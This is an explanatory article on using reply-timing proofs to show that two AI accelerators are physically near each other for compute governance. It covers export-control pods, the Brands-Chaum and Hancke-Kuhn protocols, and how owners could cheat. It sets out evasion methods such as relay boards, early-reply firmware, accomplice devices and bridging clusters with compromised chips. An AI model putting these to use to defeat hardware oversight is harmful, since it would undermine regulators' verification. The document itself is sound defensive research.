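# Proving that two AI chips are close together by timing their replies: relay, distance fraud and collusion

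## What would a proximity proof between two AI chips show, and who would want it?

A proximity proof is evidence that two devices are within a stated distance of each other. One device sends the other a short, unpredictable question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the other device can be. Cryptographers call this distance bounding. According to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026), Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced it in 1994 as a defence against relay attacks, in which a thief passes messages between, for example, a contactless payment card and a distant terminal.

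AI governance researchers have recently looked for ways to check remotely where the chips that train AI models are and how their owners have connected them. A proximity proof between two chips would be one tool for this. The setting differs from a card payment, where the cardholder and the bank both want to keep the thief out. In a data centre, a single owner may control both chips, the cables between them and the power switch, and may be the party the proof has to guard against. The remote verifier, which the proof has to convince, may be a regulator or a foreign government that never enters the building and receives only signed reports.

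### Chips, links and keys

An accelerator is a processor built for AI workloads, usually a data-centre GPU. The governance literature usually uses Nvidia's H100, now an older chip, as its example. The largest models need thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, and the exchange slows as data travels further from the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that an H100 exchanges data with its own memory at about 3 terabytes per second. NVLink, the short link to neighbouring accelerators, carries 900 gigabytes per second, and PCIe, the general-purpose connection through which data reaches the wider network, carries 128 gigabytes per second. Chips on the fast links usually sit centimetres apart in a server or a metre or two apart in a rack, while the slower network connects racks across a hall.

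Training depends on this traffic far more than everyday use of a model does. During training, many copies of the model work in parallel and must regularly pool their gradients, the corrections each copy has computed for the model's weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a model with 671 billion parameters would have about 1.3 terabytes of gradients to send and receive at every step, which would last roughly ten seconds. They estimate that a group of 72 GPUs that only answers users' requests with the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. The estimates are rough, but the gap is large enough that a bandwidth limit could in principle block large-scale training without disrupting everyday use.

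An accelerator can also hold a device key, a secret signing key that identifies the chip and is meant never to leave it. The H100 relies on keys that the factory fuses into the GPU, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Device keys make remote attestation possible. The chip signs measurements of its own state, such as which firmware it has loaded, and a distant party can use the matching public key to check that the report came from that chip. Attestation alone doesn't show where the chip is, because the signature is equally valid whether the chip is in the next rack or in another country. It also fails if the owner extracts the key and loads it into another device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this attack against schemes for locating chips.

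### Who has asked for such evidence

Demand for proximity proofs goes back to a 2024 RAND study in which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a small pod of preauthorised chips that communicate with each other at full speed while the hardware restricts their bandwidth to everything outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Thiergart, gives a pod size of 128 chips, with fast links between them and enough outside bandwidth for the text going in and out, but too little for gradients. Ansari traces one figure for the outside limit, less than 1 gigabyte per second, to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls. At 1 gigabyte per second, sending the 1.3 terabytes of a single training step would take about 22 minutes.

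No accelerator on sale enforces such a limit, and Ansari rates the chip-level version "speculative". Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a software version on two servers with two GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation sent about 10 kilobytes per second. A hard cap of 1 megabyte per second kept the forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. But their monitor ran on machines the owner controls, and they call it trivially spoofable.

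It is still unclear how anyone outside the building could rely on a pod's configuration. O'Gara and colleagues include remotely attesting the integrity of a fixed-set pod and detecting tampering with it among their open problems. This is difficult partly because no single component has information about the whole pod. A server's main processor has access to its own connections, and a network card or switch has information only about the devices plugged directly into it.

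A second group of proposals is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small auxiliary chip that checks what the accelerator does and signs statements about it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how this design could verify the configuration of devices. A user might show that its devices form only small clusters with limited bandwidth to the outside world, and so avoid more detailed checks. Or a data-centre operator might show that all the devices it bought for a site are currently networked together, which would prove that none has gone to another facility. Export-control agencies would want the second proof, and so would honest operators, who today have little to offer except inspections. In the inspections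 Scher and Thiergart describe, foreign inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave.

A proximity proof would fill a gap in the diversion example. In the procedure Petrie and Aarne describe for forming a cluster, the owner declares which chip may send data to which. The guarantee processors look up one another's public keys, if necessary after an outside authority has approved the list, and then exchange the session keys that encrypt the traffic. This produces a record of which chips can read which data, but no step measures time. An owner who had moved a chip to another city could connect it over a long fibre and have it complete the same exchange and be recorded as a member of the cluster. The chip would work slowly, and somebody monitoring its performance might notice, but the record would not show the move, whereas a timed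 reply would.

### Near, linked, isolated

The proposals mix three claims that need different evidence. Two chips are *near* if they are within a given distance of each other. They are *linked* if data can pass between them at a useful rate. A group of chips is *isolated* if its only links to anything outside the group are the ones its owner has declared.

Proving that two chips are close together does not show that they have a useful link. The timing test needs only a few bits in each direction, so two accelerators on neighbouring shelves may pass it without a high-bandwidth connection. Chips can also have a useful link when they are far apart. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

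Isolation is the hardest of these claims to support because it concerns every wire that might exist, and timing replies on a cable the verifier knows about gives no information about one the owner has hidden. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want the owner's attestation to cover all links between servers, but they acknowledge that their prototype monitored only the main network card and the PCIe traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping all the information-carrying wires between a cluster and the outside world and computing hashes (short digital fingerprints) of everything that passes, so that an auditor can later demand the underlying data. Someone would still have to make sure that no wire was left untapped.

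A proximity proof shows that two chips are near each other, but not where on Earth they are. An owner could ship a whole rack abroad and every pair inside it would still pass. To tie chips to a site, the verifier must establish the position of at least one device, the anchor, in some other way, perhaps by a single visit. Every other chip should then answer the anchor directly. If each chip proved only that it was within 10 metres of the next, a chain of a thousand chips could stretch for 10 kilometres.

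### What added delay does to the evidence

A chip's owner can delay a reply with a longer cable, a buffer in the path or a program that waits, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. For this reason, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), which reports timings of rented GPUs against internet servers in known places, describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence. A fast reply shows that the answering chip is near, but a slow reply fits any distance from zero up to the farthest that light could have travelled out and back in the measured time.

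How useful a proximity proof is depends on what a cheat would want the verifier to believe. Suppose a rule forbids moving chips off site, and an operator has declared 10,000 accelerators in one hall but secretly sold 500 of them abroad. The verifier asks each declared chip for a timed reply to an anchor in the hall, and accepts only replies fast enough to imply a distance below 100 metres. If the device keys are still inside the chips, the 500 sold abroad cannot reply in time. Adding delay would only make them seem farther away, and a missing reply counts against the operator. An honest operator will also sometimes have to account for missing replies, because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, accelerators in large clusters fail at a rate that is not negligible. The simplest way to do so is to produce the dead chip for inspection.

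Suppose a rule requires two pods of 128 chips to stay unconnected. An owner who wants to break it puts the pods in neighbouring racks and runs a fast cable between them. The verifier asks a chip in one pod to time a reply from a chip in the other. The owner sends this test through a buffer that delays it by 10 microseconds, so the signed report gives a maximum distance of about 1.5 kilometres. That bound is correct, since the chips are two metres apart, but it doesn't show that the pods are unconnected. If the owner blocks the test, the verifier learns even less.

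A regulator could try to reverse the presumption. For checks on a chip's country, O'Gara and colleagues suggest treating a chip as being in a restricted place if the measurements cannot rule that out. This works because an honest owner can show that the chip is near a landmark somewhere permitted. Applied to the pods, the same presumption would treat every pair as joined until proven otherwise, but timing between two pods could never prove that they are separate.

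A verifier can use proximity proofs to show that two pods are far apart if it has a trusted anchor at each site and knows the distance between the anchors. If each pod is within 10 metres of its anchor, and the anchors are 50 kilometres apart in different cities, the pods must be nearly 50 kilometres apart. This does not show that the pods are isolated from each other, since a fibre can join the two cities.

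The fibre need not reach many chips, either. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could split a training run between supposedly separate clusters, let each work on its own share of the data, and use a few compromised devices as a bridge to secretly pass averaged gradients between the clusters. This would cost much less than tampering with every chip. The bridge does not need much bandwidth if the clusters exchange results rarely. In one of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's runs, the servers synchronised only once every 500 steps, which cut the traffic between them from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their alarm still caught the bursts, but only because it was monitoring the link that carried them. A timing check would not detect the bridge, because the compromised devices are where they ought to be and can answer as promptly as the rest.

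A proximity proof suits rules that a cheat would break by removing chips, but it is of little use for rules broken by joining chips together. Of the two flexHEG examples, it could support an operator's claim that nothing has left the data centre, but not a user's claim to an exemption for having small clusters. For the fixed set, it could show at most that the members of a pod are still in one place.

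### The state of published work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a distance-bounding protocol between two accelerators, or a test of one. The most similar experiments time a GPU from far away. Alpay and Alpay placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of the data centre its provider had named, using 168 measuring points on the public internet. The closest point alone could only show that the GPU was within 79 kilometres of it, and a 10-metre bound would be almost eight thousand times tighter than that. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) also has a server query a distant GPU. It proposes recognising the chip by small manufacturing differences, because an owner with physical access might extract its key. Tee and Happel tested this recognition on 24 GPUs without locating them.

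Petrie and colleagues come closest to this idea. In discussing location, they note that the trusted landmark could be another flexHEG device, and that precision could be very high if the landmark were close by. They do not develop this into a protocol or give figures for how precisely one accelerator could time another. Research on payment cards, car keys and computer networks covers such details, but conclusions drawn from it about accelerators remain inference until someone builds a working system and attacks it.

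## How does timing a reply limit the distance between two devices?

One chip, the *timing chip*, sends a challenge to another, the *answering chip*, and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Part of this round-trip time is travel in both directions. The rest is the *processing delay*, the time the answering chip and the link electronics take to receive the challenge and produce a reply. The distance limit depends only on the travel time, so whoever checks the result has to decide how much of the round trip to attribute to processing.

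### From a time to a distance

Call the round-trip time t, the processing delay p and the distance between the chips d. The signals travel for t − p and cover the distance twice. They cannot move faster than c, the speed of light in vacuum, which is about 30 centimetres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). So 2d is at most c × (t − p), which gives

d ≤ c × (t − p) / 2

The distance between two devices is at most the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time, after subtracting the time spent processing. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) uses this formula for contactless cards. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. If a reply takes 26 nanoseconds and processing accounts for 6 of them, the chips are at most 3 metres apart.

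The timing chip measures t, but nobody measures the processing delay p from outside, so the checker has to assume a value. If that value is too high, the owner can place the answering chip farther away than the formula allows. For example, if the checker subtracts 6 nanoseconds and the owner builds electronics that reply in 1, the owner gains 5 nanoseconds, which allows an extra 75 centimetres. A safe bound therefore subtracts only the shortest delay that any device could achieve. Subtracting nothing is safer still, but in the example it raises the bound from 3 metres to 3.9. *GDB* (Capkun, El Defrawy and Tsudik, 2010) requires a processing delay that is negligible next to the travel time, because a device with more computing power could otherwise obtain a false bound.

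In practice, the checker picks the largest distance it will accept, d, and works out the longest round-trip time that still counts as near, the *acceptance threshold*. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* gives it as 2 × d / c plus the longest time an honest device may need to reply. For 3 metres and 6 nanoseconds, the threshold is 26 nanoseconds. The threshold has to allow for the slowest honest chip, but a cheating owner will use the fastest electronics available, and the time saved lets the owner hide extra distance.

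### Why the formula uses the speed of light in vacuum

Signals in a data centre travel through cables, at about two thirds of c in ordinary glass fibre and at a similar speed in many copper cables. A signal takes about 10 nanoseconds to travel 2 metres through fibre, so the round trip takes about 20 nanoseconds. The formula uses c, so it gives a bound of 3 metres for that time. Using the speed of light in fibre instead would give the true distance of 2 metres.

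That more accurate figure holds only if the signal stayed in ordinary fibre, and the owner controls that. The owner could swap the cable for a radio link, a laser beam through the air or hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air instead of glass. Signals move at nearly c in all of these, so they could make the round trip between chips almost 3 metres apart in 20 nanoseconds. A checker who assumed ordinary fibre would certify those chips as 2 metres apart. The error grows in proportion to the distance, so a limit of 100 metres would allow about 150.

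Alpay and Alpay take this risk with rented GPUs. They assume signals travel at two thirds of c, which they call conservative, so a reply after 0.79 milliseconds gives them a limit of 79 kilometres. At the vacuum speed of light, the limit would be 118 kilometres. Internet routes are indirect and routers add delay, so the smaller figure is probably safe for a provider that relies on the public network, but it would not be safe against an owner who lays a straight, fast link for the purpose.

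*So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) recommends a medium that carries signals as close to the speed of light as possible, which rules out sound and makes wires and fibre less suitable. Some designers had chosen ultrasound because sound is a million times slower than light, so simple hardware can time it. But an attacker can put one device beside the timing device and another beside the answering device, and connect the two by radio. The first picks up the challenge, and the second plays it to the answering device almost at once. The reply returns in the same way. The sound travels only a few centimetres at each end, so a device a kilometre away seems to be in the same room.

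An owner can still fit a faster cable when the distance is calculated using c. Honest chips joined by 2 metres of ordinary fibre need 20 nanoseconds for the round trip. The threshold must allow that time, so it also admits a cheat's chips 3 metres apart on a faster link. The certified distance, "within 3 metres", is still true of both pairs. Longer cables loosen the bound further. If a 5-metre fibre connects two neighbouring servers, the signals travel its full length, and that link can't give a bound tighter than 7.5 metres.

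### Why an ordinary signed message will not do

The formula assumes that the answering chip replies after the challenge arrives, but an owner who can predict the challenge can have the chip reply early. If the timing chip sent the same message every second, a chip 1,000 kilometres away could send its answer 3.3 milliseconds before each message was sent, and the reply would arrive as if the chip were nearby. The challenges therefore have to be unpredictable, and the timing chip must never repeat a session. Tee and Happel make the same point about their method of recognising GPUs. If there were only one measurement to ask for, an owner could store the answer, move the GPU and keep sending the stored copy.

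The reply has to depend on the unpredictable challenge, because otherwise the owner could send it at any time. It also has to depend on a secret inside the answering chip. In a protocol called Echo, the answering device just sent the challenge back, and Hancke and Kuhn point out that any device placed close to the checker could do that.

Signing is slow and takes a different time on each occasion, which makes a signature hard to use as the timed reply, even though it seems to meet all these requirements. The timing chip would send a random number, the answering chip would sign it with its device key, and the timing chip would time the whole exchange. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) judges the variation in signing time too large for distance bounding, which can tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. On Hancke and Kuhn's cards, even a simpler keyed function took several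 milliseconds, and each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 150 kilometres of distance.

An owner can also hide a large distance by speeding up a long computation. Tee and Happel's GPU measurement takes about 2.9 seconds, so running it 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 4,300 kilometres. They list overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) as one way to do this.

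Timing is also less reliable when the chips exchange whole messages. Hancke and Kuhn note that the lower layers of a communication system synchronise, check for errors and retransmit before a program receives any data, which makes the arrival times less precise. Clulow and colleagues describe how an owner could exploit long challenges. The answering chip guesses the last bit of the challenge and starts its reply before that bit arrives. The guess is right half the time, and one right guess is enough to shorten the measured time. If the chips exchange separate one-bit challenges, a lucky guess helps in only one round.

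In *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, Brands and Chaum (1994) dealt with these problems by putting the slow cryptography before and after a *fast phase*, in which the chips exchange single bits and the answering chip performs at most one elementary operation on each.

### Brands and Chaum: commit, reply, sign

That operation is XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Chips can do it with a few transistors. The protocol for a run of n rounds is as follows.

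1. The answering chip draws n secret random bits and sends the timing chip a *commitment* to them. This is a short fingerprint, computed with a hash function, which fixes the bits without disclosing them.
2. The timing chip draws n random challenge bits and keeps them to itself.
3. In the fast phase, the timing chip sends one challenge bit. The answering chip immediately returns the XOR of that bit and its own secret bit for the round. The timing chip records how long this took, and the next round begins.
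4. The answering chip discloses its secret bits, which opens the commitment, and signs the challenges it received and the replies it sent.
5. The timing chip checks that the disclosed bits match the commitment, that every reply is correct, that the signed challenges are those it sent, and that no round took longer than the threshold.

Here is a run with four rounds.

| Round | Secret bit | Challenge | Reply (XOR) |
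|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the owner of a distant answering chip tries to make it seem near by programming it to reply before each challenge arrives. In round 3 it sends a 1, the challenge turns out to be 1, and the correct reply would have been 0. The commitment stops the owner from claiming afterward that the secret bit for round 3 was 0, which would make the reply correct because 1 XOR 0 is 1. Guessing would get the chip through all four rounds one time in sixteen, so real runs need many more rounds.

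Now suppose the answering chip is honest but distant, and an attacker is next to the timing chip. Before round 2, the attacker sends the distant chip an invented challenge, 0, and receives the reply 0. That reply reveals the secret bit for the round, so when the real challenge, 1, arrives, the attacker can return the correct reply in time. But at the end the distant chip signs a list with a 0 in round 2, where the timing chip had sent a 1. The attacker cannot forge a signature on a corrected list, so the run fails.

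Four secret bits have only sixteen possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and see which one matches the commitment. To prevent this, the answering chip hashes its bits together with a long random number, which it reveals at the end.

Brands and Chaum also described a simpler variant, in which the replies are random bits unrelated to the challenges and only the final signature links them. It works against an attacker in the middle but fails against a dishonest owner of the answering chip, who can send the replies without waiting for the challenges.

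### Hancke and Kuhn: two registers of bits

Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for cheap cards powered by the reader. It omits the commitment and the signature, but the two devices must share a secret key.

1. The two chips exchange random numbers that they will never use again.
2. Each chip feeds the shared key and both numbers into a keyed function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The result is 2n bits long. Each chip splits it into two registers of n bits, register 0 and register 1.
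3. In the fast phase, a challenge of 0 calls for the next bit of register 0, and a challenge of 1 calls for the next bit of register 1. The answering chip returns that bit and discards its counterpart in the other register.
4. The timing chip compares the replies with its own copy of the registers and checks the times.

With the same four challenges as before, a run might look like this.

| Round | Register 0 | Register 1 | Challenge | Reply |
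|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The chips finish computing the keyed function before the clock starts, so a slow computation doesn't loosen the distance limit. In the fast phase, the answering chip only looks up one of two stored bits, which Hancke and Kuhn say takes a few gate delays (the time a signal takes to pass through a few elementary circuits).

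The discarded bits protect against an attacker who sends challenges to the answering chip in advance. In one run the attacker can obtain only one bit per round, and the real challenge may require the other. *Quantifying pervasive authentication* (Pavlovic and Meadows, 2009) explains that this protection disappears if the chips ever use the same random numbers twice. In the example, an attacker who sends 0, 1, 1, 0 receives 1, 0, 0, 1. Sending the opposite challenges, 1, 0, 0, 1, in a second run with the same numbers would yield 0, 0, 1, 1, and the attacker would then know both registers in full.

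Pavlovic and Meadows also identify a weakness that a dishonest owner of the answering chip could exploit. In rounds 2 and 4 of the example, both registers hold the same bit, so an owner with access to the registers can work out the reply without the challenge and have the chip send it early. On average, the registers match in half of all rounds.

How much the owner gains from early replies depends on whether the checker uses the average time or the longest. Ignoring processing time, an honest reply from a chip 9 metres away takes 60 nanoseconds. If the chip answers rounds 1 and 3 honestly and its early replies in rounds 2 and 4 arrive after 10 nanoseconds, the average is 35 nanoseconds, which suggests a distance of 5.25 metres. The longest time is still 60 nanoseconds. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* describes distance bounding as a check on the average response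 time, but a checker should use the longest time against a dishonest owner.

The order in which the chips exchange their random numbers also matters. If the answering chip sends its number second, its owner can try many candidates and pick one for which the registers agree unusually often. In a run of 128 rounds, the registers agree in about 64 places on average, but the best of a million random candidates would agree in about 90. An accelerator can try that many with little work. Pavlovic and Meadows consider such a choice infeasible because a good hash function does not let anyone aim for a particular result, but the owner can still gain something by trial and error. Hancke and Kuhn allow any order, but for two accelerators, the answering chip should send its number first, before its owner can learn the timing chip's.

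Hancke and Kuhn estimate that on a noise-free channel their protocol needs about twice as many rounds as Brands and Chaum's for the same security. They expected to offset the extra rounds on noisy radio links, where the checker can accept a run with a few wrong replies, while Brands and Chaum's protocol would have to send all the bits again over a slower, error-corrected channel. Cables corrupt far fewer bits than radio does, so this advantage is probably smaller between two accelerators.

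### A version for two chips and a distant verifier

In both protocols, the device that times the replies is also the party that wants to be convinced, but in a data centre the two are separate. Hancke and Kuhn say that their protocol proves nothing to a third party who distrusts the timing device. Both devices hold the same key, so either could compute every reply alone and fabricate a record of a run that never happened.

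Brands and Chaum's protocol is the better starting point because the answering chip signs with its own key. An accelerator can already sign for remote attestation, so it does not need the simplifications that Hancke and Kuhn made for cheap cards. The design below combines parts from published work, but the combination is new and untested.

1. The remote verifier draws a fresh random number and sends it to both chips, together with their two identities and the number of rounds, say 128.
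2. The answering chip draws 128 secret bits and sends the timing chip a commitment that also covers the verifier's number and both identities.
3. The timing chip draws 128 challenges from its own random number generator, runs the fast phase and records the time of every round.
4. The answering chip opens its commitment. It signs the verifier's number, both identities, the challenges it received and the replies it sent.
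5. The timing chip checks all of this and signs a report with the verifier's number, both identities, the number of rounds, the longest round-trip time, the full list of bits and the answering chip's signature.
6. The remote verifier checks both signatures against the public keys it has on file, recomputes the replies and applies the distance formula.

The verifier's number prevents the owner from submitting an old report, made before a chip was moved. It also shows that the test took place between when the verifier sent the number and when the report came back. If the verifier allows an hour for the reply, the owner has time to fetch a chip from another building, so a deadline of a few seconds is better.

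The challenges must not be derived from the verifier's number, because that number reaches the chips through the owner's network. An owner who could compute the challenges from it would send them to a distant chip in advance. If the verifier wanted to choose the challenges itself, it would have to encrypt them so that only the timing chip could read them.

The report should give the measured time and let the verifier calculate the distance. If the longest time is 26 nanoseconds, a verifier who trusts that processing takes at least 6 nanoseconds can conclude that the chips are within 3 metres of each other. If someone later demonstrates a link that replies in 2 nanoseconds, the verifier can go back to the old reports and change the bound to 3.6 metres without repeating any tests. Alpay and Alpay's certificates similarly contain a summary of the measurements, so that a distant checker can recompute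 the result without a GPU. They also contain hashes that would no longer match if somebody altered a figure.

The remote verifier can recompute the replies in this way, but it cannot recompute the time and has only the timing chip's signature for it. It therefore has to trust that the timing chip runs the expected firmware and that the chip's device key has never left it. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* describes a similar proposal for ordinary computers, in which a trusted device, such as a smart USB stick, sits beside the machine under test and helps a remote verifier notice when the machine has passed an attestation request on to another computer. The objection to that proposal is that the trusted device has to remain intact in a place its user does not control, and the same is true of a timing chip in the owner's data centre.

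The chips can reduce this dependence on one device by timing each other. In a mutual version that Capkun and colleagues describe, each reply also serves as a challenge. The first chip sends a challenge bit, and the second returns the XOR of that bit and a secret bit of its own. The first chip works out the secret bit and mixes it into its next challenge, and the second chip times how long that challenge takes to arrive. For 128 rounds, the fast phase takes 257 messages, compared with 512 for two separate runs. Each chip then signs the longest time it measured. If the owner had tampered with only one chip's clock, the two times would differ.

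## What are the mafia, distance and terrorist frauds?

Researchers have named four frauds that make a distant device seem near to a device that times its replies. They differ in which devices cheat and where those devices are. In this literature, a device is *honest* if it follows the protocol exactly. An untouched accelerator is therefore honest even when its owner uses the equipment around it, such as cables and switches, to deceive a regulator. An accelerator with altered firmware is dishonest, and so is an emulator, a device that uses another chip's extracted device key to answer in that chip's name.

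### Who cheats, and from where

In a *mafia fraud*, the timing device and the answering device are both honest, and a third party between them makes them seem closer than they are. *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea to a puzzle that John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl who cannot play chess takes on two grandmasters by post. She copies each one's moves to the other and so wins one game or draws both. Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio turned the puzzle into an attack on identification schemes at the Crypto conference in 1987. The name comes from Adi Shamir's earlier claim that his Fiat-Shamir scheme would stay secure even after a million uses in a shop owned by the Mafia.

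An attacker can relay messages without understanding them. In 2005 Hancke relayed the signals of a contactless card over 50 metres by radio. The common standard for such cards lets a card ask the reader to wait almost five seconds, which is long enough for a relay across thousands of kilometres. In a data centre, an owner could move an intact accelerator to another city and put a small relay board in its old slot, beside the timing chip. The board would exchange messages with the accelerator over a long fibre.

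Many authors use "relay attack" and "mafia fraud" for the same thing. Avoine and colleagues use "relay attack" only for an attacker who copies messages unchanged, and "mafia fraud" for one who may also invent or withhold them. The distinction matters for timing because copying a message always takes at least the travel time to the distant device. To pass the timing check, an attacker has to guess and send something before the true reply can arrive.

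If the third party sits between two chips that really are close together, the protocol's upper limit on their distance is still correct, so there is no fraud about the distance. However, the protocol cannot detect the third party.

In a *distance fraud*, the answering device is dishonest and far away, with no help near the timing device. Brands and Chaum described it first, according to *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine, 2014). The fraud arose from the defence against relays, because relying on reply times gives a dishonest device a reason to reply early. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a person under house arrest whose ankle tag reports from elsewhere as if it were at home. An owner could do the same with a relocated accelerator by loading firmware that sends each reply before the challenge arrives.

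In a *terrorist fraud*, a distant, dishonest device has an accomplice near the timing device. The dishonest device gives the accomplice what it needs to pass one run, without handing over its long-term key. Desmedt and his co-authors also described this fraud in the late 1980s. The person under house arrest could leave a friend beside the monitoring station. In the data centre, the relocated accelerator could send the current session's secret bits to a cheap board in its old slot, and the board would answer the timing chip without delay.

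*Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) defined the fourth fraud, *distance hijacking*. Here a dishonest distant device passes off an honest nearby device's replies as its own, without that device's cooperation. An accelerator abroad could, for example, claim the replies that an untouched accelerator in the original rack gave to the timing chip.

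Cremers and colleagues sorted attacks with a short series of questions. If the answering device is honest, the attack is a mafia fraud. If it is dishonest and acts alone, the attack is a distance fraud. If other parties take part, the attack is distance hijacking when at least one of them is honest, and is grouped with terrorist fraud when none of them is. These categories cover every attack as long as the timing device, or verifier, is honest. Cremers and colleagues assume it is, because a verifier that cheated would only be attacking itself. That is reasonable for a payment terminal, but a dishonest timing chip in a data centre falls outside all four frauds.

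### The odds against Brands and Chaum's protocol

In a distance fraud on Brands and Chaum's protocol, the distant chip has to send each reply before the challenge arrives. It has already committed to its secret bits, so each early reply has a 1/2 chance of being right, and the chip's chance of passing all n rounds is (1/2)^n.

In one of the two mafia fraud strategies that Avoine and colleagues describe, the attacker sends invented challenges to the distant chip early, as in the four-round example above. The final signature then passes only if the invented challenges match the real ones in all n rounds, which has probability (1/2)^n.

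The attacker can also answer the timing chip with guesses first, then forward the real challenges to the distant chip and get a valid signature on them. The attack works only if the distant chip's replies match the guesses, which again happens with probability (1/2)^n. Mixing the two strategies does not help, because the attacker has to guess one bit per round in either case, a challenge in the first strategy and a reply in the second.

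No protocol with one-bit replies can push an attacker's chance of success below (1/2)^n over n rounds, because the attacker can always guess every reply and relay the other messages. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) points out that two-bit messages lower the chance to (1/4)^n. Each round then carries twice as many bits, so the same level of security takes half as many rounds but the same total number of bits.

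### Early questioning in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol has no final signature, so an attacker can question the distant chip early without leaving a record of the wrong questions.

Suppose the attacker sends the distant chip one invented challenge per round. Half the time the invented challenge turns out to equal the real one, and the attacker already holds the correct reply. In the other half the attacker holds a bit from the wrong register and has to guess, which succeeds half the time. The chance per round is

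1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and the chance of passing n rounds is (3/4)^n. Over four rounds that is about 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Brands and Chaum's protocol.

A distance fraud has the same odds of success. The two registers agree in about half of the rounds, so an early reply is certain to be right in those, and the owner has to guess in the rest.

The owner's odds improve if they can try random numbers for the answering chip until the registers agree unusually often. Avoine and colleagues calculated the effect for up to 2^23 tries, about as many as a single PC could make in a second in 2010. With 20-bit registers, about eight of those tries should make the registers identical, which would let the owner pass every round without waiting for a challenge. With 49-bit registers, the best of a million tries typically leaves about 8 rounds in which the registers differ, so the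 owner passes about one run in 256. The (3/4)^n figure for distance fraud therefore holds only if the answering chip has to send its number first.

### Twenty rounds or forty-nine

A common target is a success rate of about one in a million, or 2^-20, which is one in 1,048,576. Brands and Chaum's protocol reaches it with 20 rounds by definition. For Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the number of rounds has to satisfy (3/4)^n ≤ 2^-20, so

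n ≥ 20 × ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 48.2

With 48 rounds the attacker succeeds about once in 993,000 runs, which just misses the target, and with 49 about once in 1.3 million.

These are the odds for a single run. An owner who can retry without penalty, at 100 runs a second, would pass a one-in-a-million test after about three hours on average. The remote verifier should therefore count failed runs against the owner, or ask for more rounds, which take very little time between two accelerators. With 128 rounds, the odds are about one in 10^16 for Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and one in 3 × 10^38 for Brands and Chaum's. Accepting one wrong reply in 20, to tolerate errors, raises the chance of a successful distance fraud on Brands and Chaum's protocol from one in a million to about one in 50,000.

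Much of the research since 2005 has tried to get close to (1/2)^n without a final signature, because cheap contactless cards can't easily compute one. One design stores the replies in a binary tree whose size grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Accelerators can compute signatures, so they don't need such a compromise.

### Why an accomplice always succeeds

More rounds do nothing against a terrorist fraud. In Brands and Chaum's protocol the fraud works as follows.

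1. The distant chip draws its secret bits, makes its commitment and sends the secret bits to the accomplice beside the timing chip.
2. The accomplice answers each challenge at once with the XOR of the challenge and the secret bit.
3. After the fast phase, the accomplice sends the list of challenges to the distant chip.
4. The distant chip opens the commitment and signs the challenges and replies with its device key.

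Every reply is correct and on time, and the signature is genuine. The verifier does not time the signature, so the distant chip can produce it from anywhere. For a run of 128 rounds, the accomplice receives 128 secret bits, which are useless in the next run because the distant chip draws new ones each time. The device key never leaves the distant chip.

The fraud is even easier against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. The distant chip computes both registers, 256 bits for 128 rounds, and sends them to the accomplice. The protocol requires no signature, so the distant chip can go offline before the first challenge. The accomplice succeeds in every run, whatever the number of rounds. Hancke and Kuhn excluded this case by assuming that the answering device does not collude with anyone closer to the reader. Brands and Chaum left protection against the fraud as an open problem, according to Avoine,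 Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua.

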